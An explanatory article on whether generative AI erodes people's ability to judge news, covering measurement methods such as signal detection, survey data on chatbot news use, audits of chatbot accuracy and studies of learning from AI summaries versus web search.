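# Media literacy and generative AI: does AI weaken the public's ability to judge news?

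## What is media literacy, and how would one measure its loss?

Media literacy is the ability to find, understand, evaluate and make media messages, such as newspaper articles, advertisements, films and social media posts. Schools and libraries taught it long before chatbots existed. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Many people now read AI summaries instead of news articles, or ask a chatbot whether a story is true, and the same software makes false stories and pictures easy to produce. A common fear is that these changes are making the public worse at judging news. This is hard to test because "worse at judging news" can mean several things, and some of the obvious ways to measure it give wrong answers.

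Organisations word their definitions of media literacy differently but largely agree on the main skills. The basic definition from the US National Association for Media Literacy Education, *Media Literacy*, uses five verbs: access, analyze, evaluate, create and act. News Co/Lab's *New literacies* (2019) compares a range of definitions, nearly all of which include finding, understanding, acting on and creating media. Organisations agree less on how media literacy relates to neighbouring literacies. *MLN Definitions* (2024), from the advocacy group Media Literacy Now, treats information literacy as part of media literacy, while the Council of Europe's *Media and Information Literacy* uses one umbrella term for both. These differences matter mainly to researchers. In *The potential for media literacy to combat misinformation* (2025), Anstead, Edwards and colleagues reviewed research from 2011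 to 2021 and found that varying definitions of media literacy and of misinformation made it hard to draw conclusions across studies.

### One story, four literacies

In a hypothetical example, a reader's phone shows the headline "Common sweetener doubles stroke risk, study finds" above a two-sentence AI-written summary.

Information literacy is the ability to recognise when one needs information, and then to locate, evaluate and use it. In this example, the reader would notice that two sentences don't settle the question, and would look for the study or for what a health agency has published about it. Media Literacy Now gives the example of asking whether a website really belongs to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and whether it is the best place to learn how many people work in farming.

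News literacy is the part of media literacy that concerns news. Taylor & Francis' *Getting savvy about media literacy* describes it as teaching readers the practices journalists use to judge credibility. A reader using these practices on a story about a study would look for a named reporter, a comment from someone outside the research team, and a second outlet that did its own reporting. If the story said a risk had doubled, the reader would also want to know the original risk, because an increase from two cases in a million to four is a doubling.

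Media literacy in the full sense includes all of that, and also asking who made the story, who gains if people believe it, whose view is missing, and why the feed showed it to this reader. It also covers what the reader creates, which in this case is probably a message sending the link to a diabetic uncle.

AI literacy means knowing what AI systems do, where they fail, and how to use and question their output. A reader who has it knows that a language model writes what is likely to come next, that the result can be fluent and wrong, and that an AI summary of an article may leave out a detail such as "in mice". The reader can then check the summary against the article, or choose not to use AI. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) presents the school framework that the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the European Commission launched in June 2026. The framework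 includes deciding when not to use AI among the capacities that pupils should develop.

The four overlap heavily, and in practice most of them involve what educators call lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it and its author. Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) argue for teaching media and AI literacy together. Their *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* is the first draft of a framework for testing both in PISA, the OECD's international school assessment. They argue that people who know media but not AI will miss how software filters and frames what they see, and that people who know only the technical side of AI will miss whose values and biases its output reflects.

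### Three things that could erode

Suppose the reader of the sweetener story has used AI for news every day for two years. That reader might now be worse off in three separate ways.

Readers might judge news less accurately while using AI, either because its summary is wrong or because its confident answer discourages them from checking. To test this, researchers would give one group true and false stories with an AI tool, give another group only the stories, and compare the two groups' judgments.

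A reader might also lose unaided judgement, the ability to judge news without AI help. Measuring that loss requires testing people without the tool after they have been using it. Their unaided judgement can easily get worse while their judgement with AI help improves, just as someone who uses a spelling checker may send letters with fewer mistakes than ever but spell worse by hand.

A reader might also keep the ability to judge news but lose the willingness to use it. Someone who has seen too many fakes may stop believing accurate reports, or stop reading news at all. Surveys of trust and news avoidance are relevant here, as is a pattern in test answers described below. A fall in trust counts as a loss of literacy when people doubt accurate reports along with false ones, but not when they only lose trust in outlets that deserve less of it.

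Most of the public worry is about unaided judgement. The worry is usually that using AI for news gives people less practice at judging it, which weakens the skill, which leads them to believe more false news. False news here means a fabricated or factually wrong claim presented as news, in most studies one that fact-checkers have rated false. Each of these effects could fail to occur even if the one before it did.

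Whether AI use reduces practice depends on what people did before. A reader who used to open three articles and now reads one summary gets less practice, but someone who only glanced at headlines loses none and may check more than before if a chatbot makes checking easy. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues list cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to an outside tool, among the growing risks to young people. Offloading does damage if the skill then fades from lack of use. Showing that requires testing the same people without AI, before and after a period of using it, and comparing them with similar people who did not use it. Researchers at MIT have tried something close to this with a chatbot. A survey in which heavy AI users score badly would not show that AI weakened their skills, because people who find news hard to judge may be the ones who turn to AI.

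Weaker skill may not lead to false beliefs, although this looks like the most certain step in the argument. People can avoid much false news without detecting any, by sticking to reputable outlets. They can also have the skill and not bother to use it. And AI can mislead people without weakening their skills, since a wrong summary can give even a skilled reader a false belief on the first day of use.

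### Testing judgement with headlines

In the standard experiment, participants see a couple of dozen headlines, often laid out like Facebook posts with a picture, and rate how accurate each one is. Some of the headlines are true and some are false. The simplest score is discernment, which is how much more accurate a person rates true news than false news:

discernment = average rating of true news − average rating of false news

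The test needs both true and false headlines, because someone who calls everything false would get full marks if all the headlines were false. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point with a memory test. A participant who answers "yes, I saw this one" to all 25 faces from an earlier list might have an excellent memory or none at all, and nobody can tell which unless the test also includes new faces.

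Even with both kinds of headline, a single score can mix up two things, the ability to tell true from false and a general tendency to believe or doubt. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates them. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, set out how it applies to news. It needs two numbers from each reader. The hit rate is the share of true headlines that the reader accepts as true, and the false alarm rate is the share of false headlines that the reader accepts as true. From these come:

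d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The z in both formulas converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The curve thins out near the ends, so going from 97% to 99% changes z much more than going from 50% to 52%.

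In the model behind the formulas, every headline feels plausible to the reader to some degree. True headlines feel more plausible on average, but some false ones feel more plausible than some true ones. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two groups. It is 0 for someone who guesses, and about 4.65 for someone who accepts 99% of true headlines and 1% of false ones. Response bias, or c, is where the reader draws the line between believing and not believing. It is 0 when the reader makes both kinds of error equally often, positive when the reader is reluctant to believe, and negative when the reader believes easily. These signs apply when a hit means accepting a true story. Some researchers instead count catching a fake as a hit, which reverses the sign of c.

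Now suppose a reader takes a course whose only message is that the media lie.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines accepted | 70% | 50% |
| False headlines accepted | 30% | 15% |
| d′ (sensitivity) | about 1.05 | about 1.04 |
| c (response bias) | 0 | about 0.52 |

Before the course, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.30) is about −0.52, so d′ is 1.05 and c is 0. Afterwards, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.15) is about −1.04, so d′ is 1.04 and c is 0.52. The course's organisers could truthfully report that belief in false news has halved. But the reader tells true news from false only about as well as before, and has become less inclined to believe any news.

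Outside the test, this reader may well make more mistakes after the course than before. Suppose 95 of every 100 stories the reader sees are true. Before the course, the reader wrongly rejected about 28 of the true stories and believed one or two of the false ones, some 30 mistakes in all. After it, the reader makes about 48 mistakes, nearly all of them rejections of true stories. In slides for a June 2025 talk, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, the researchers Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay warn that programmes against misinformation may be harmful if they foster this kind of general scepticism. Likewise, if people who live among AI-generated fakes begin to accept fewer false stories, that alone does not prove they have become better at judging news, because they may also be rejecting more true stories.

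The simple discernment score is also misleading in this example. The gap between true and false headlines accepted shrank from 40 percentage points to 35, which looks like a small loss of skill, although there was practically none. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show how large this error can be on a scale from 1 to 7. They modelled three raters with the same ability. One spreads ratings across the whole scale, one rarely gives high ratings, and one gives mostly 1s and 7s. Their discernment scores are 1.00, 1.18 and 2.18. Higham had met the same problem when marking essays after moving from Canada, where the average mark was about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. Higham had to lower a whole batch of marks, although Higham's opinion of the essays had not changed.

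Their remedy is to use the ratings only as cut-offs, not as numbers. They count only the 7s as "believed", then the 6s and 7s, and so on down the scale. At each step, they plot the share of true headlines believed against the share of false ones. The area under the curve measures how well a rater tells true headlines from false ones, and it is nearly the same for the three modelled raters. It is also a useful check on d′, which assumes the two bell curves are equally wide.

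Readers may also doubt some news more than other news. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) separate out a third quantity, myside bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's own views. A reader who believes everything from one party and nothing from the other can have a c near zero overall.

### How well people do

The best available baseline comes from Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*. They pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated 2,167 news items. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 results, and the average ratings differed by 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 1.12). The similarity between this d and the d′ of the invented reader above is a coincidence. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), true news averaged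 about 0.60 and false news about 0.36, which is a real gap but doesn't suggest that people were sure what to believe.

People erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Pfänder and Altay measured how far ratings of true news fell below "completely true" and how far ratings of false news rose above "completely false", and the shortfall on true news was larger (d = 0.32). People distinguished true from false about equally well whichever political side a headline favoured, but they were much more sceptical of headlines that favoured the other side.

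Averages can hide differences between individuals, so the two researchers also examined individual answers from about 42,000 participants. About 80% rated true news above false news, and about 12% did the reverse. Each participant rated only a few headlines, so some of that 12% will be due to chance.

Pfänder and Altay conclude that most people have the skill to spot false news, at least of the kind in these studies, and that those who fall for it may lack motivation or attention. If that is right, it weakens the last link of the chain, since a modest loss of skill would matter less than whether people bother to use the skill they have. A sizeable limitation is that nearly all the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, which pick claims for their own reasons. In three American papers, researchers instead collected headlines from news outlets as they appeared, and had participants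 and fact-checkers rate them soon after publication. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much. So the finding that people are too sceptical may partly reflect which headlines researchers chose. Bryanov and Vziatysheva (2021), in *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, had already warned that the choice of items and outcome measures could explain some of the results in this field.

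The baseline also draws mostly on Europe and the United States, which supplied 88% of the participants, while Africa supplied 2%. Researchers can't detect a decline just by comparing scores from an old study and a new one. Discernment averaged 1.28 in studies with a four-point scale and about 0.9 in those with a yes-or-no question, a difference that could hide any plausible effect of two years of chatbot use. A fair comparison over time would need the same scale and equally difficult headlines, which is hard to arrange because headlines become dated.

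Pfänder and Altay worked mainly with average ratings, so the criticism from Higham and colleagues applies to their work. They acknowledge this and report that their main findings hold when measured with sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) in the studies where they had individual answers. Newer studies increasingly measure both from the start. Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026) did so for claims about Russia in *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition*. They found that people who relied on newspapers had higher sensitivity, while those who got news through messaging apps had lower sensitivity and stronger biases.

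### What a headline test misses

Unlike ordinary readers, people in headline experiments don't choose the headlines, can't click on them, and know that they are there to judge accuracy. Being asked to rate accuracy may make them more careful than they usually are. Much of media literacy also lies in choosing which sites and people to follow before seeing a headline, and much of the rest in looking for a second source afterwards. A reader who feels unsure about the sweetener story, looks it up and gets it right is more literate than one who guesses well from the headline, but the usual test would give the guesser a higher score.

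This gap is serious when the question is about AI, because choosing and checking are the tasks people hand over to a chatbot. Someone could keep a d′ of 1.05 on headlines for years while losing the habit of opening the original report.

Vargas-Madriz and colleagues see the same weakness in short test questions, where pupils' answers may not match what they would do in real life, and they propose adding longer tasks. In their sample task, the pupil plays a journalist whose manager sends a link to a trending story in a chat window and needs to know whether the newspaper can publish it. The pupil opens the story, searches in a simulated browser, and opens the results that look useful. The pupil then reports whether the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, and gives the addresses of the sources that support the verdict. Examiners could see whether the pupil looked beyond the first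 page, as well as whether the answer was right. The draft may still change, and the test is due in 2029. Most of the fifteen-year-olds who sit it will have had chatbots around since primary school, and there will be no earlier round to compare them with.

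## How do people get news from AI, and how accurate is it?

The share of people who use AI chatbots for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, and 1% call AI their main source of news. These figures come from the Digital News Report 2026, an annual survey run in dozens of countries by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) covers standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. If getting news from chatbots weakens people's judgement, it can't yet have done so for most of the public, and nearly everyone it might affect still gets news in other ways.

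Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, where people already get much of their news through social platforms. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the Digital News Report, said on the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that 14% of people in South Korea use chatbots for news, compared with 4% in the United Kingdom, the lowest share in the survey. She also said that use in the United States has hardly changed.

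### Who uses chatbots for news

Younger people use chatbots for news more than older people do, but only a minority of them do so. Among the youngest respondents, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest, although the biggest rise over the year (four percentage points) was among people aged 25 to 34. Surveys from 2025 show the same pattern but differ on the size of the age gap. A footnote in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by public broadcasters, lists several of them. In that year's Digital News Report, 15% of under-25s got news from AI each week, while in a six-country survey only 8% of people aged 18 to 24 did. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that 12% of adults under 50 got news from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with about one in ten of all adults.

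People who get news from chatbots are also unusually interested in news. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the heaviest news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Use is also higher at the political extremes (16% on the far left and 15% on the far right), probably because people there tend to follow the news more closely. Ross Arguedas points out that using a chatbot for news takes some effort, because someone has to open it and type a question.

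The people who have taken up chatbots for news are therefore largely those who had the most practice reading it, and they could lose the most practice if chatbots replace that reading. They may also have judged news better than average before they started using chatbots, so high scores among chatbot users would not show that chatbots had helped them.

### The AI people didn't ask for

Many more people encounter AI in a search engine than go to a chatbot for news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Simon (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 57% of respondents had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the past week. On news sites, 20% had seen a bullet-point summary written by AI. In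 the six countries with earlier data, 9% had deliberately used AI for news, up from 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2025.

Not all of those search answers concern news. For some searches about breaking stories, Google shows a row of articles instead of its AI summaries, called AI Overviews. When Reuters Institute researchers tested this in Britain, they got no AI summary for searches about the latest news on the war in Iran, but they did get summaries for background questions about it. Readers who want to understand a story are therefore quite likely to see an AI answer first.

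Estimates of how many people get news from AI depend heavily on what the survey counts. The Reuters Institute's figure of 4% covers people who used a standalone chatbot for news in the past week. Only three months after that figure was published, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reported the number in its title from a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Any survey that also counts AI answers in search engines, or people who use AI for news less than weekly, will get a much higher number than the Reuters Institute's.

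### How far people trust it

In the 2026 survey, 37% of people said they trust most news most of the time. This is the lowest level since 2015, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Chatbots are unlikely to account for much of the fall. Their use for news has grown as trust has fallen, but only one person in ten uses them for news in a given week.

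Even fewer respondents, 20%, trust news from chatbots. Among chatbot users the figure is 44%, compared with 17% among non-users. People who already trust chatbots may be more likely to start using them, or people may come to trust them after getting answers that seem right. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations. Chatbot use is also higher in countries where trust in them is higher, and this correlation is much stronger than the one for social media. The Reuters Institute attributes the difference to people running into news on social media whether they trust it or not, but mostly going to chatbots on purpose.

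Simon's survey found even more trust, with 72% of people who had used AI for news saying they trusted the answers. Those respondents were thinking of answers they had used, and they lived in a different set of countries, which may explain much of the gap between 72% and 44%. When Simon and colleagues asked why people use AI, however, 64% chose speed and ease, and only 21% said it gives them more reliable information than other sources. Many users seem to find the answers quick and good enough, without thinking them better than journalism.

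This kind of trust is harmless if the answers are mostly right, or if people check the ones that matter. Complete trust does more damage. BBC research from 2025, which the EBU study quotes, found that just over a third of British adults completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35.

### What people ask chatbots to do

The Reuters Institute asked people in 45 countries and territories who use chatbots for news how they use them, allowing more than one answer. The right-hand column below adds what readers no longer do themselves with each use.

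| Use | Share of users | What the reader hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Asking follow-up questions | 42% | Finding the answer, but not deciding what to ask |
| Getting the latest news | 35% | Choosing the stories and the outlets |
| Summarising news | 34% | Deciding which details matter |
| Judging how reliable a source is | 33% | Much of the checking, and perhaps the verdict |
| Making news easier to understand | 30% | Working through a difficult text |

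Of these uses, follow-up questions are the most likely to involve critical reading. Someone who sees a headline about a sweetener doubling the risk of stroke might ask whether the study was in people or in mice, as a news literacy teacher would hope. But the survey did not separate questions that test a story from questions that only fill in background, such as "what is a stroke?" Users' reasons for turning to chatbots are similarly mixed. The most common was wanting more depth or explanation, at 42%, followed by speed, at 39%.

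Asking a chatbot whether a source is reliable replaces the skill of judging sources more directly than any other use in the table, though it looks like the most media-literate one. A reader who accepts the chatbot's verdict has done no lateral reading, but the verdict is still an improvement for someone who would never have checked at all. A reader can also use the chatbot for part of the check, by asking who owns the site and who has criticised it, and then opening the links.

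The practice is rare, since a third of one-tenth of the population is only about 3%. It ranks highest in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Readers there may have good reason to want an opinion from outside the local media.

Asking a chatbot for summaries or the latest news replaces more of the ordinary work of reading. When a chatbot picks the stories, readers no longer choose the outlets, so they can't protect themselves by sticking to reputable ones. Summarising is the most common use in Britain and Canada, while getting the latest news is the most common in Taiwan and South Korea, where many people already relied on news aggregators. Chatbots may change little for those readers, since software was already choosing their stories. Some users may see a wider range of reporting than before, because 35%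 say they use chatbots to compile stories from different outlets.

### Do they still open the articles?

The most widely repeated figure from the Digital News Report is that 4% of respondents across 27 countries and territories said they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. PPC Land, a marketing news site, presented the 4% as a share of chatbot users, which would mean that 96% of them rarely or never look at the original source.

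In fact it is a share of everyone in the survey, including the large majority who don't use chatbots for news and so have nothing to click on. About 9% of respondents in those places do use them for news, so the share among users is:

4% ÷ 9% ≈ 44%

Because both numbers are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere between about 37% and 53%. Ross Arguedas said on the podcast that the low figure largely reflects how few people use chatbots for news. National figures are also higher as a share of chatbot news users. In South Korea, 14% of people use chatbots for news, so the country's 8% is more than half of users. Britain's 1% is roughly a quarter of users, although rounding makes that estimate very loose.

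The figures for search and social media need the same correction, since they too are shares of all respondents. The University of Navarra, which publishes the Spanish edition of the report, gives figures for Spain that appear to make this correction. The original source is consulted by 53% of people who get news through search engines, 46% of those who get it through social media, and 38% of those who get it through chatbots. Among all Spanish respondents, the figures were 22% for social media and 3% for chatbots. Most of that gap exists because more people get news through social media, though chatbot users also seem slightly less inclined to open the article.

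Chatbot users also click through for different reasons than search and social media users do. Of the chatbot users who click through, 51% want more detail, against about 60% of search and social media users. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from the same survey that 44% of chatbot users who click do so to verify facts and 43% to check the source, well above the shares for search and social media. This is encouraging for anyone worried about critical reading, but the figures cover only keen news readers who click through.

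All of this is self-reported. People forget, and some will claim to check more than they do because checking sounds responsible. The answer also depends on who is asked. Reeves (2026) reports a lower figure in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, with one in four ChatGPT users saying they click through to links. Many people use ChatGPT for recipes or homework and have less reason to look for a source than someone following a news story.

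Browsing records don't depend on people's memory. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used data for 2019 to 2024 from comScore, a company that tracks the browsing of a large panel of Americans. Panel members took up chatbots at different times, so the researchers could compare how browsing changed for new users and for people who had not started. New users visited more websites, and the increase lasted, which suggests that chatbots did not keep them away from the rest of the web. Their use of search engines also rose for a short time.

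The researchers also recruited 226 people who let a browser extension record every page they visited in 2025. Even among the chatbot users, only about 8% of browsing sessions included a chatbot. They visited an average of 20.8 different sites in sessions with both a chatbot and a search engine, compared with 17.1 in sessions with search alone and about 6 in sessions with a chatbot alone. In about 60% of the chatbot-only sessions, they mostly returned to a single site, often the chatbot itself. When people switched between the two tools within a session without switching back, 60% of the switches were from search to the chatbot.

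This is good evidence against the idea that chatbot users stop visiting websites, but it is less informative about news. Gholami and colleagues counted sites of every kind, including shops, so their count doesn't show whether people checked news stories. People may also take up a chatbot when they start a new job or a large project, which would send them to more websites anyway. The researchers suggest that people may be adopting chatbots for more complex tasks. They also cite a 2025 paper by Padilla and colleagues, which used comScore data too but found that search activity and visits to some types of website fell after people adopted chatbots.

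The comScore records end in 2024, so they can't show how people behave now that AI answers are common at the top of search results. Gholami and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of Google searches end without a click to another site. The EBU study quotes the *Financial Times* as saying its search traffic had fallen by 25% to 30%. Many people who used to click only wanted a quick fact, so neither figure shows how many of the lost visits would have involved any checking.

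### How often the answers are wrong

If fewer than half of chatbot news users regularly open the original article, most depend largely on the chatbot's answer being right. The largest test of chatbots' accuracy on news is a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 news questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, a search tool that answers in prose. They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025.

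They then graded 2,709 answers on five points: whether the facts and quotations were accurate, whether the sources supported the claims, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether it attributed opinions to a broadcaster that the broadcaster had not expressed, and whether it gave enough context for a reader who knew nothing about the subject. They rated each answer on each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

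The EBU reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common serious problem, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues would have been about 34%.

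When a journalist at Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini answered with a joke from a satirical radio programme and presented it as serious reporting by Radio France. It also linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information, so a suspicious reader who clicked the link would have found nothing to confirm or correct the answer. Bad sourcing is therefore a problem for media literacy even when the facts are right, because readers who try to check an answer can't do so from the sources it gives.

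The study also found improvement. In a smaller BBC test of the same four assistants, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had significant issues. In the BBC's part of the second round, the share was 37%. The comparison isn't perfect, partly because the journalists chose the free versions only for the second round. The assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% in the second round compared with 3% in the first, so a reader was less likely to be told that no good answer was available.

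These products have changed a good deal since the spring of 2025, so the 45% figure is best read as historical. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television was still quoting the October 2025 results in its report on an EBU event.

Chatbots did much better in a newer test, which Huo (2026) reported in August in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*. The American broadcaster NPR, which had also taken part in the EBU study, ran the test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They turned false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia into questions. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

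*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test of six chatbots and four search engines using 30 questions. One question, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", was based on an event in June 2026, when Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot caught the false assumption in the question.

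The weak result for summaries above search results probably matters more to the public than the better result for chatbots. In the nine-country survey, 57% of people had seen AI answers in search in the previous week, several times the share who use chatbots for news.

### Why the audits disagree

The two audits used different questions, which can explain why their results seem to conflict. In the EBU study, the share of answers with a significant issue, leaving sourcing aside, varied widely with the wording and subject of the question. It was 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 14% for where Elon Musk comes from, but 47% for the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing, and 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, which is partly a matter of opinion. An auditor could therefore get an error rate of about 10% or nearly 50% from the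 same assistants, depending on the questions chosen.

NPR and NewsGuard based all their questions on false stories. That is a sensible way to test resistance to propaganda, but like a headline test with only false headlines, it can't distinguish good judgment from rejecting everything. Auditors would also need to ask about surprising stories that are true.

The error rate depends just as much on what counts as an error. The EBU found significant problems in 45% of answers, the figure most people quote, but significant accuracy problems in only one in five. The 45% includes answers with correct facts but a missing or useless link. Someone who only wants to know what happened might not care about that, but a journalist grading the answer would care a great deal, especially if the mistake were attributed to their employer.

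Errors of context are harder to count, but auditors who look for them tend to find them. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that subtly made conspiracy theories seem more legitimate. A test that records only whether a chatbot rejected a false claim could miss these failures.

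The instructions and the date also affect the result. The EBU's journalists began their questions with a request to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, such as "Use DW sources where possible" for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Few ordinary users write that. The request might have steered the assistants towards good reporting, or encouraged them to credit a broadcaster for things it never published. More than a year also separates the EBU's answers from the publication of NPR's results, so some of the difference is probably due to improvements in the assistants. Answers may change much faster than that. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a regular benchmark of chatbots, and called its first report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. If an audit includes each question only once, it can't show whether the answer would have been different at another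 time.

The two audits differ most in whether they compare AI with anything else. The EBU's journalists did not grade search results or ordinary news articles by the same five criteria, so their figures show how often the assistants fell short of a professional standard, but not whether readers would have been better informed without them. NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines, and the chatbots did better.

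For many people, search engines are a fair comparison for chatbots. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they have cut back more on search engines than on news sites. But the comparison is wrong for the keen news readers who make up much of the chatbot news audience. Someone who would once have read a Kyiv correspondent's full report on the monastery, and now reads a chatbot's paragraph instead, may well be worse informed, even if the paragraph is better than the first page of search results.

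## Do people think less when AI reads for them?

People who read a chatbot's paragraph instead of a full report do less work, and in most experiments they also learn less and check less. There is much less evidence on whether they become worse at judging things on their own.

Cognitive offloading means letting a tool do mental work, and people did plenty of it before chatbots. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) note in *Learning by Chatting?* that people who rely on search engines tend to remember where to find information instead of the information itself. This is often worthwhile, but AI summaries differ from search engines because they also take over some of the reading.

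### What the reader stops doing

Suppose a reader sees a headline claiming that a common sweetener doubles the risk of stroke and wants to check it. With an ordinary search engine, the reader has to choose search words, open a few results and combine the information in them. Each step takes a small judgement, such as whether a site is selling something or whether "linked to" means "causes". If one page describes a study in mice and another describes hospital patients, the reader notices the mismatch, which may be the first sign that the headline is unreliable.

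An AI summary selects and combines information before the reader sees it. Jin Ho Yun, a marketing professor quoted by New Mexico State University, says that AI systems "pre-package" information, while traditional search makes people compare sources themselves. Readers of summaries therefore get less practice at comparing sources. They also see fewer warning signs, because findings from mice and from patients are blended into one smooth paragraph.

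People can offload some work and still do the important thinking themselves. A calculator does the arithmetic, but the student still has to decide what to calculate. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason calculators and spreadsheets did not reduce what students retained, whereas generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they kept. Asking a chatbot to translate a Korean news article is like using a calculator, because the reader still has to judge whether the article is true, but a reader who asks "is this true?" and repeats the answer leaves that judgement to the chatbot.

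Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They think this can be rational, since deferring to a system that knows more is sometimes the best choice. Researchers can only detect it when the AI is wrong, because a reader who checks a correct summary and one who accepts it without checking end up believing the same thing.

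### Summaries compared with links

Yun and Shiri Melumad, another marketing professor, tested what happens when people read an AI summary instead of searching the web. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in all, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). In most of the experiments, according to Melumad's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025), people learned about a topic from either a chatbot or Google for as long as they liked, then wrote advice about it for a friend.

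*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments in which people learned about a topic from AI summaries or web search, then wrote advice about it. In the first experiment, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden. Across the experiments, people who used AI summaries spent less time learning and less time writing. They said they had learned fewer new things, and felt less that the advice was their own. Their advice was also shorter and more alike from person to person. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. They found the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy.

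To test whether Google users had gained deeper knowledge only because Google showed them more, Melumad and Yun ran a version with 1,979 people who could type only one query. Everyone received the same facts regardless of what they typed, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The summary group still developed shallower knowledge. In another version, about healthier living, people who read Google's AI Overview also developed shallower knowledge than those who read its ordinary results, which suggests that the format matters and not just the brand of tool.

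Adding links did not solve the problem. Melumad and Yun gave some participants a chatbot that supplied live web links beside its answers. Once people had the summary, Melumad writes, they "weren't motivated to dig deeper into the original sources", and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people using standard Google. Agarwal and Sen found a similar pattern in a field experiment with more than 1,000 users, reported in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*. AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by about 39.8%, and people were no more satisfied with their searches. These results suggest that better citations may not be enough to get readers to check sources.

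Melumad and Yun based their finding of "shallower knowledge" on participants' own reports, human judges and software that analysed the texts, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. These are reasonable measures of how much people took in, but none of them tests whether someone can spot a false claim. Short advice can also be good. Hedrih adds that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of what they wrote, so they had little reason to go beyond a summary that seemed sufficient. However, later experiments found the same pattern with topics that mattered personally to participants.

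Mittal and colleagues studied something closer to everyday reading. For eight days, participants used either ChatGPT or Google to learn about nutrition and meal planning, and kept a diary of how they did it. The Google users added "-ai" to their searches to exclude AI summaries. The table gives the share of diary entries that mentioned each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
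| Choosing information by how credible it seemed | 0% | 31% |
| Checking it against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Going back regularly to particular sources | 0% | 19% |
| Browsing with no specific question | 9% | 44% |
| Following up with their own questions or links | 37% | 28% |

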